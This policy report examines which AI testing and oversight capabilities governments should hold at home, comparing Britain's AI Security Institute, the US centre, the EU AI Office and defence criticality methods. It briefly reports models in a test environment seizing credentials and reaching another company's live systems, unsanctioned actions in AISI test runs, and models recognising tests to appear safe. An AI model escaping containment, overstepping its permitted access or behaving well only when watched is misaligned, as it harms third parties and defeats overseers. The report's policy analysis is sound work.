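# Which AI safety capabilities a government must hold at home to oversee frontier AI systems

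## What must a government be able to do to oversee an AI system it did not build?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, but their users, and the people some users harm, live all over the world. Most governments therefore had no part in building these models and may have little legal power over the companies that did. To oversee a frontier model, a government must know what the model can do and how it behaves, and must be able to act on that knowledge.

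The British government faced this problem in April 2026. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, and ministers had to decide what to tell hospitals, power companies and everyone else with a network to defend. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos and found it well ahead of every earlier model at attacking computer systems. They gave ordinary advice, which was to put cyber risk on the agenda of the next board meeting, get certified under the government's basic security scheme and sign up for its free warning service. Black, in *Letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security*, then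 told companies regulated by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that Ofcom expected them to follow the national cyber agency's guidance.

Other European governments had much less information. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic and had learned something about how the model worked, but it had no direct access to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Of eight European cyber agencies that Politico asked, only the BSI had been in contact with the company, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. Seven weeks after the announcement, European Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco to ask for information and access, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

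### The oversight cycle

To oversee an AI system it did not build, a government has to learn that the model exists, get access to it, test it, interpret the results, decide what to do, watch the model in use, and respond when it fails. These steps form a cycle, because the government uses what it learns from a failure in the next test. The cycle depends on four technical capabilities: evaluation, interpretability, secure compute and incident response.

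Evaluation means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* first tested the model on puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden "flag". Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was then tested on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the testers estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

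Ministers need someone on the government's side who understands the tests behind those numbers, because the scores alone are not enough to decide what to do. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system. Mythos failed a second simulation, which would matter more to a power company because it included industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the exercise, so the failure is very weak evidence that the industrial equipment is safe. Performance was also still improving when the testers reached the limit of their computing budget.

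Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict what it does. It is narrower and more technical than reading test results well, which takes experience with tests. It is valuable for oversight because testing has a weakness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test may give the same answers as one that always behaves well. Examining their internal computations might distinguish the two, but the report describes current tools as dependent on assumptions and rarely competitive in practice.

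Secure compute means computers that can run a model or a dangerous test without theft, leakage or escape onto outside networks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes this to poor containment by the operators and rejects the talk of models "going rogue". It adds that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model. A state that tests models can also cause incidents itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems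 and people in ten of AISI's own test runs.

Incident response covers detecting, reporting, containing, investigating and repairing harm caused by an AI system. It starts while the model is in ordinary use, when the government sees little of the traffic. The developer of a closed model sees most of its traffic, but once a model is free to download, nobody sees all of its use.

| Step | What the government has to do | Capabilities it draws on |
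|---|---|---|
| Learn | Find out that a model exists or is coming | Contacts with developers, reporting rules |
| Get access | Obtain the model, or a connection to it, early enough to matter | Secure compute, if the model is to run on government machines |
| Test | Measure abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Evaluation, secure compute |
| Interpret | Judge what the results mean outside the test | Evaluation, interpretability |
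| Decide | Warn, restrict, buy, or leave alone | Legal authority and political judgement |
| Watch | Follow updates, misuse and new ways round the safeguards | Evaluation again, incident response |
| Respond | Contain the harm, find the cause, repair | Incident response, with help from the other three |

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) divides the field somewhat differently, using an existing scheme of six capacities: assessment, access, verification of developers' claims, security, "operationalization" (turning methods into institutional practice) and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem. These cover most of the cycle, but the scheme has no separate heading for dealing with an accident. A government needs one, even if a research agenda perhaps does not.

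### Weights and levels of access

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Whoever has the file and enough computers can run the model, alter it, or train the safeguards out of it. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Once a government has the file, it needs nobody's permission to examine such a model, but it does need enough computers to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

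The developer of a closed model decides how much a tester sees. Black-box access lets the tester send questions and read the answers. White-box access exposes the weights or the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between the two, at which testers can, for instance, see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or train the model further on their own data.

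The level of access limits what a tester can find. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still know how to carry one out, so a black-box tester may learn more from a version without the refusal training than from the public product. Testers cannot try every question a user might ask, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). White-box methods can uncover capabilities that questioning misses, but they also give a careless or dishonest tester more to leak, including, at worst, enough information to reconstruct parts of the model. One remedy is to let testers work on the internals through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

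Testers need some information from outside the model, such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to this information "outside-the-box" and notes that all such access still depends on the developer's discretion. Time also limits testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week.

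Saying that a government "has access" to a model is not very informative, because different configurations of the model can produce different results. By September 2026 the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But neither the Commission nor Anthropic had disclosed which configuration of Mythos the agency had, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

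### Who does the work, and on what terms

A government can rely on four parties to evaluate an AI system: the developer, a private evaluator such as the non-profit METR, an allied government's institute such as the United States' AI testing centre, or its own staff. In their written policies, most governments rely on the developer. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Ninety of the provisions provide for self-assessment and thirty allow for an independent third party, including some that offer a choice and are counted in both groups.

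The developer knows its model best and has every kind of access to it, but it also wants to sell the model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave two reasons for employing testers in government. Outsiders could not verify the results of companies' tests, and tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments have. A good private evaluator can largely solve the verification problem. The need for secret knowledge is harder to meet outside government, but governments do clear contractors for secret work, so "only governments" is probably too strong. An allied country's institute can handle secrets, but it follows its own ministers' priorities.

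No single party has to do every part of an audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and examines who does each in nine high-risk industry regimes. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses the auditors. The study describes these arrangements but does not measure which works best. A small state could still divide the work this way, using a test that an ally designed, paying a private firm to run it, and judging the evidence itself.

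The terms on which a government can use a capability matter as much as who holds it. A government owns a capability when it controls the people, tools and machines involved and nobody abroad can withdraw them. It has assured access when a law, treaty or contract binds another party to provide the capability when the government needs it. It buys a capability when it relies on what the market offers at the time, and the seller may stop selling.

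These terms apply separately to the testing and to the model under test. Britain has its own testers but no assured access to models, because AISI has no statutory mandate and companies choose what to submit, as Schwab and colleagues point out. The Commission looked to its legal powers for access. In the spring of 2026, while it was still asking for Mythos, a spokesperson said it would secure access if needed once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had offered its own new model voluntarily. A legal power is more reliable than a company's goodwill, but both may fail against an order from the company's own government, like the one in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

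### Producer states and dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China producer states and describe all other countries as dependent states, to varying degrees. They put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's computing power for frontier AI at roughly 90 per cent. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but Schwab and colleagues place both companies below the frontier, based on estimates of the computing power they used.

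A dependent state runs into trouble early in the cycle, when it needs access to the system. It has to persuade a company it can neither license nor tax to grant that access, and it may have to persuade the company's government too. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted new OpenAI and Anthropic models to go through American review before AISI tested them.

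A producer state has jurisdiction over the company and can demand whatever it wants from it, if it passes the necessary laws. But it may lack people who can interpret what the company provides, because so many of them work for the companies. Hosting the developer also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the government knows what to do. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that two months after the Mythos announcement, technology leaders in American agencies still lacked clear direction from the White House on how to get the model and use it on their networks. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", and *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (Atlantic Council, 2026)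 criticizes existing testing systems. Both are directed at the United States. A producer state that cannot check its companies' claims depends on them much as a foreign government does, except that it can change the law.

Whether a state should train its own frontier model is a separate question, partly because training costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent evaluation, including skilled staff, costs tens of millions of dollars a year, and that domestic computers for running open-weight or licensed models cost tens to low hundreds of millions. They expect a single large training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. These figures are rough, but even fairly large errors would not close the gap.

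The main reason to keep the questions apart, ahead of cost, is that a British or German frontier model would not have protected hospitals from an attacker using somebody else's, and the government would still have had to find out what Mythos could do. States have other motives for training models, such as economic growth or a defensive tool that no foreign government can switch off. Only one argument for training them concerns oversight, which is that people who have trained large models understand them better. That argument has some merit, but adapting an open-weight model teaches some of the same skills, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs single-digit millions of dollars.

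## Which capabilities have governments built so far, and under what mandates?

Governments have so far built mostly evaluation capabilities. Britain opened its institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). These bodies have staff who can test models, but hardly any of the bodies can require a company to provide one. The European Union's AI Office has had that power since August 2026, though it has a much shorter record of testing than the British institute.

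### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team inside government. A committee chair complained about the taskforce's "continual name changes" in evidence published by UK Parliament. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told MPs that the institute's name would change again, with "Security" replacing "Safety" to reflect its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

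No other institute covered here has published figures that match the resources of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing in national research programmes, and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Besides testing models for dangerous abilities, some of its staff study how to make models behave as intended, and others study how to keep control of a model that does not.

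The government's October 2026 Budget added £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a new national laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a larger figure of £500 million, but this also covers cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it pays for testing.

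AISI's publications include test results, a report on trends in frontier AI and its testing software, Inspect. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Inspect may be one of AISI's more durable contributions, because it is free software that foreign institutes can keep using whatever happens to their relations with the UK.

The institute is part of a government department and has no founding statute, so its independence rests largely on custom. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks from AI, and the letter was published at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Parliament has no special claim on the institute's time either. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that a meeting requested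 in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### Should AISI have legal powers?

AISI's lack of power over companies has worried MPs almost from the start. In May 2024 the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. That summer the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and it made a similar promise once in government. It has not introduced a bill to do so, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026).

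The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports of a draft bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turned AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. By July 2025 the government was stressing a different approach. Asked in a parliamentary question whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach works reasonably well for a hospital's diagnostic tool but does not help much with a model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use.

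The debate resumed in 2026, after Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models. In June a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. The peer did not say whether Anthropic had fixed any of the flaws by then, which matters a good deal to this argument because companies submit models for testing partly to find such flaws.

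Two parliamentary committees then called for new law. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These include the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt their deployment.

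A power of access would get the model to the testers, and a power to stop a release would let somebody act on what they found. The two should be considered separately, since AISI could hold the first while a regulator or minister held the second. The peer's proposal would have given AISI both the testing and the decision, which is quicker but makes the testers responsible for the commercial consequences of their own results. The human rights committee's new body would separate the two jobs, but this would require a second organisation staffed with people who understand frontier models, and Britain has few of them to spare.

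There are real objections to giving AISI even the narrower power. Most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the business committee concedes. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch there later or not at all. AISI also says its close work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop their models, and a company compelled by law might share only what the law requires. Nobody knows how much companies would still cooperate after a legal demand, because Britain has never made one.

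Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that AISI can no longer take early access for granted, after the White House had companies withhold new models from it for 17 days in the autumn. They mainly recommend that AISI do more work that doesn't depend on it. They want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and to set the standard for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure. AISI's current remit is security research, so ministers would have to widen its mandate for this work too.

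The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee in September that the government was still considering the full range of interventions. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, an October speech, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already gives ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety. Rough describes it as aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, and ministers had not used it by October, so it looks like a poor way to obtain unreleased models. At the end of November the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

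### The American centre

The United States has jurisdiction over most of the world's leading AI developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models. Its AI safety centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

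CAISSI was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, when leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and follow the government's testing guidelines. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then gave it its present name in 2026. The administration has also changed how the government as a whole assesses models. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified framework for assessing models' cyber capabilities and seeks to choose "trusted partners" for early access to new models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The administration still relies a good deal on companies' consent. In September 2026, President Trump asked companies to join a voluntary safety pact and police themselves, but did not explain how the government would check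 that they did.

In April 2026 the US government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent institute has also been acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began to ask why. AISI changed its director in 2026 too, but it kept publishing.

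Despite its silence, CAISI may still be testing. Some of the work may have become secret, which would be reasonable for findings about how to break into computer systems. Classified reports can still inform American civilian and military officials, but they are of no use to the public or to foreign governments without clearance, neither of which has another way to check what a company claims.

In the autumn, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to ABC News anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that political appointees will tone down findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that a small office, little noticed in government, will gain prominence and perhaps money from being closer to the president.

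Both the critics and the optimists could be right, since an office can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to contradict the people who make them. The centre had apparently stopped publishing before the new arrangement began, which is evidence against blaming the arrangement for everything. Still, an informal reporting line is a poor basis for independence. Nobody has written down what the White House may ask for or change, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had softened a finding or it was mild to begin with. If the centre started publishing again, that would be some evidence against the critics, and a larger budget would be evidence for the optimists.

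A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet tell how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

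After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In November the centre still had a budget of $10 million a year and had not been renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation, as the bill proposes. Even if the bill became law, Congress would have to appropriate the money it authorises separately. Establishing the centre in statute would also not necessarily require companies to submit their models to it.

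On the same day, the committee backed a permanent National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing for researchers and students. It is the closest American counterpart in these bills to the national computers that AISI can use, but it is meant for academic research, not government testing.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. It enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates general-purpose models directly and also requires developers of models that carry "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction, among the twenty they studied, that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

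Those duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to three per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

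The Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and the AI Office has relied on outsiders from the beginning. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help. Five of the six contracts covered specific risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control over a model, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. The sum is small compared with AISI's £66 million a year. The Commission has staff who can commission a test and interpret the result, but it has chosen to buy much of the specialised testing.

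Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile and that its implementation has been repeatedly delayed. The powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether he is right about enforcement. The Act also does not apply to systems sold solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and national governments hold most of the secret knowledge that some tests require. The AI Office has no intelligence service to draw on, whereas Britain has put its testers close to its intelligence services, and one recent director of AISI came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

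| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; part of a government department | No statute of its own; part of the Commerce Department | The AI Act |
| Power to demand a model | None | None of its own; companies cooperate voluntarily | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Money | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | About €9 million of outside testing contracts offered in 2025 |
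| People | More than 100 technical staff | No permanent director | Commission officials, with outside experts for specialised tests |
| Computing | Priority access to national research machines | No dedicated public resource in the 2026 bills | Can test over the developer's own connection |
| Publication | Test results, research and software | Stopped by August 2026 | Guidance and a code of practice for developers |

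### Smaller institutes

Most institutes in other advanced economies are small, and governments often put them inside existing organisations. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a public information technology agency. The institute writes guides to evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and does not regulate anyone. Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute.

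France went furthest in avoiding a new organisation. It set up its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 by linking four existing bodies, including the national cyber agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a separate legal entity. This saves time and provides staff who already have security clearance, but they answer to four employers, each with other work to do.

Canada started its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, much of it for research. A year later, Australia announced an A$29.9 million institute to advise existing regulators. Neither institute can order a company to submit a model.

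South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute by name, which gives it a statutory basis that AISI and CAISI lack but does not make it a regulator. Several of these institutes also work together through an international network.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues offer the best available check on whether these cases are typical, with a sample of countries as different as Kenya and Switzerland. In June and July 2026, five researchers read the original laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills, without relying on summaries or news reports. They recorded each relevant provision separately and sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious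 incidents. If a thorough search found nothing in an area, they recorded that too, after asking an outside expert about that country's results.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas, and only five of those have more than one provision in each.

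Thirty provisions require a national authority to carry out evaluations, while twenty-three create evaluation bodies or programmes that bind no one. Almost no evaluation body in the sample has the power to act on its findings. In the wider group of public authorities involved, four in five got their mandates before general-purpose AI became a subject of regulation.

A testing body without powers can still be useful. AISI has none, but ministers relied on its results when they warned British companies about Mythos. Advice from people who have tested a model can also change what a government buys or what it tells its hospitals to do, neither of which requires power over the developer. But such a body depends on others for access to the model and for decisions about how to respond to its findings.

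The study is a draft, and it leaves out voluntary commitments by companies, although AISI's access depends on such cooperation. It also leaves out defence and national security, because so many of the rules there are unpublished that the researchers could not tell a secret arrangement from a missing one. Some governments may therefore have more capacity to test models than the study counted, in intelligence agencies and defence laboratories that do not disclose it.

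## How do governments decide which capabilities must be held at home?

Defence ministries were dealing with this question long before AI institutes existed. Hardly any country makes everything its armed forces use, so ministries have to decide which industrial capabilities they must keep, a process called criticality assessment. Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada have all published their methods. They designed these methods for ships, missiles and aircraft, but a government that relies on somebody else's AI testers has much the same worry that the supplier will be unable or unwilling to help when needed.

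### Britain: own, collaborate or access

Britain has one method for technology in general and another for defence. The general method comes from *Global Britain in a competitive age*, the government's 2021 review of security and foreign policy, known as the Integrated Review. Britain can "own" a technology, which means leading its development from discovery to large-scale manufacture, "collaborate" by contributing something unique to joint work with other countries, or "access" the technology by acquiring it from elsewhere through deals and relationships. According to the review, owning always involves some collaboration and access too.

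In 2021 the government said it would make this choice for priority fields, where the benefits to society are greatest, and where Britain could lead or would run unacceptable risks by depending on "non-allied sources of supply". A 2023 UK Government policy paper still used the framework to guide its plans for each critical technology. The framework is more useful for describing the choice than for making it, because it doesn't say how much risk is unacceptable. It also assumes that the risk comes from non-allied suppliers. In 2026 the United States, an ally, twice restricted British access to frontier models, which an official who followed the 2021 wording closely might not have anticipated.

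The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence and Security Industrial Strategy* (2021) graded capabilities by how much of each Britain had to keep. It dropped the ministry's policy, in place since 2012, of buying through global competition by default. In practice, the ministry had been awarding about 35 per cent of its contracts by value, some £8 billion a year, without competition. Under the 2021 strategy, most of the industry behind a "strategic imperative", such as cryptography or nuclear submarines, had to stay in the country because the ministry saw no safe, credible or legal alternative. In a wider group of industries, Britain needed "operational independence", the ability to conduct military operations as it chose without political interference from abroad. The ministry would buy the rest from allies or the world market.

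The ministry distinguished operational independence from "procurement independence", which means making everything at home. Britain can fly a foreign aircraft and still be operationally independent if it keeps the skills to use and adapt that aircraft. The ministry listed these skills as systems integration, upgrades, manufacture of the most critical components, and testing and evaluation. It also wanted engineers who knew the designs well enough to meet an urgent need during a campaign. In December 2024, a UK Government policy paper included test and evaluation in this group of capabilities, along with shipbuilding and complex weapons.

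The British documents separate making a system from being able to judge it, which is probably their most useful idea for overseeing AI. The 2021 strategy treated good testing as a partial substitute for home production, since a buyer who can test an import knows whether it works. Its other substitutes were stockpiling and agreements with allies to help each other in a crisis. A government can stockpile an open-weight model by downloading it, but not a closed one.

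The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Industrial Strategy* (2025) kept the distinction between capabilities that must be mostly British and those that need less autonomy. It added a list of supply chain priorities, including steel, batteries and semiconductors, and for the first time a list of industries chosen for economic growth. AI is on the growth list but not among the named national security priorities. The ministry picked growth industries for their exports, appeal to private investors and benefits to civilian markets, so AI's inclusion doesn't mean the ministry thought Britain would be in danger without its own AI industry.

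In September 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence bought a semiconductor plant in County Durham whose owners wanted to sell or close it. The plant, now called Octric Semiconductors, is the only secure site in Britain that can make gallium arsenide chips, which are used in fighter jets and other military equipment. The 2025 strategy, published a year later, cites the purchase as an example of protecting a supply chain. The rescue came late, but it worked because the plant stayed in place while the sale was completed. A government would find it harder to rescue a team of AI testers this way, because the best of them could take other jobs before the sale went through.

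### The United States: scoring criticality and fragility

The US Defense Department has used a more numerical method. *Identifying and Mitigating Industrial Base Risk for the DoD* (Sleeper, Warner and Starns, 2014) describes how the department developed it and tried it out in ten pilot assessments in 2013. The method measures a capability's "criticality", or how hard it would be to replace if lost, and its "fragility", or how likely its supply is to fail.

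A team first chooses an industry, such as missiles, and filters out problems that a single programme can handle. It then pairs each remaining capability with each of its suppliers. Experts score every factor from one to five, and if they cannot agree, the team records the score that indicates more risk. The team averages the scores and plots each pair on a chart of criticality against fragility. Pairs that score high on both get a closer look before anyone proposes spending money on them.

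The table lists the factors as the department revised them after the pilots. The right-hand column is this report's own adaptation of each factor to AI testing.

| Factor | What the assessors ask | A similar question about AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| *Criticality* | | |
| Defence-unique capability | How far is there a commercial market? | Do companies buy these tests too, or only governments? |
| Skilled labour | Does the work need specialists, and are there enough? | How many people can test a model for, say, biological risks? |
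| Design knowledge | How much defence knowledge would it take to reproduce the capability? | Does writing the test require knowledge of weapons? |
| Facilities and equipment | Does the work need special ones? | Does the test need secure compute? |
| Reconstitution time | What would the delay in restoring it do to the department? | How long would it take to hire and vet a new team? |
| Alternatives | Is there a substitute that is good, quick and cheap enough? | Could another institute or company run the test? |
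| *Fragility* | | |
| Financial outlook | Might the supplier fail or leave the market? | Might the evaluator lose its funding? |
| Defence sales | How much of its income comes from the department? | Does one government or developer provide most of its income? |
| Firms in the sector | How many are there? | How many evaluators can do this work? |
| Foreign dependency | How far does supply depend on foreign sources? | Do the models or computers come from abroad? |

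The department began with nine measures of criticality and six of fragility. A statistical analysis of 138 sets of ratings suggested that five of the criticality measures were enough, and the team then added one for facilities and equipment. Fragility was harder to score because experts who knew a technology well often knew little about the finances of the companies that made it. A government would probably have the same trouble with private AI evaluators, because their skills are easier to observe than their finances.

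The pilots on single weapons programmes found little new, because programme managers already knew their own suppliers. The pilots on whole industries identified risks that several programmes shared. In December 2013 the team took the results to a committee of senior Pentagon officials to work out how to pay for remedies, but Sleeper and colleagues do not name any purchase or subsidy that followed.

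Sleeper and colleagues also report that the method never wrongly rated a capability as high risk. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experts who checked the ratings had also given the scores. A better test would be whether the suppliers rated as fragile later failed more often than the others.

A later paper, *Implementing Filters to Identify and Prioritize Industrial Base Risk* (Sleeper and Starns, 2015), explained that the danger is losing a capability rather than a particular company. The department expected to buy fewer aircraft engines and fewer ejection systems. Engine makers also have a large civilian market, while ejection systems are a military product with few suppliers, so ejection systems deserved attention first. Fighter jet engines came next, ahead of other engines, because they have few civilian equivalents. Similarly, losing one AI evaluator matters little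 if three others can run the same tests, but it is a serious weakness if only one organisation knows how to run a test, even if that organisation seems healthy.

One problem with borrowing this method is that the pilots took up to six months, and AI companies may release new models in that time. But the skills and computers needed for testing change more slowly than the models, so assessing those makes more sense than assessing dependence on any particular model.

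### Australia's list and Canada's order of preference

The Australian Department of Defence has seven Sovereign Defence Industrial Priorities, which it defines as the industrial capabilities it needs in Australia to deploy a military capability "if, when and how the Government directs". The department's *DIDS26 Factsheet* (2026) lists them, and they include aircraft maintenance, naval shipbuilding, the manufacture of guided weapons and the development of autonomous systems. Like Britain's operational independence, this definition is about being free to use equipment, so Australia can buy an aircraft abroad as long as it can repair and upgrade it at home.

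A place on the list can bring funding. The Australian Government's *Supporting our defence industry sector* (2024) announced A$183.8 million in grants for small and medium businesses, including a new programme with a stream reserved for the sovereign priorities. The list did affect funding, but only modestly, because the priorities share the money with other aims such as exports and skills. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Industry Development Strategy* (2026) kept the same seven priorities and gave companies more detail about what each covers.

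Under the "Build–Partner–Buy" framework in *Canada's New Defence Industrial Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), the government builds in Canada whenever possible, partners with trusted allies when joint development makes sense, and buys only when neither is feasible. The law firm Fasken (2026) notes that the partnerships will focus at first on Europe, the UK and the Indo-Pacific, which leaves out the United States. Gowling WLG, another law firm, says that the framework applies to all future defence purchases and that the government wants Canadian firms to win 70 per cent of defence acquisitions within a decade.

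The Canadian method starts from whether Canada can make something, whereas the others start from what would happen if the supply stopped. This makes it a poor guide for a small AI institute, because Canada could feasibly develop dozens of different tests with the C$50 million it has given its institute, and feasibility alone would not show which it most needed. The method is more helpful on buying from allies, where Canada wants to control how the equipment is operated and maintained. A contract with a foreign AI evaluator could similarly require the evaluator to hand over its test software and data, so that Canadian staff could rerun the tests on their own.

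### Work that only officials may do

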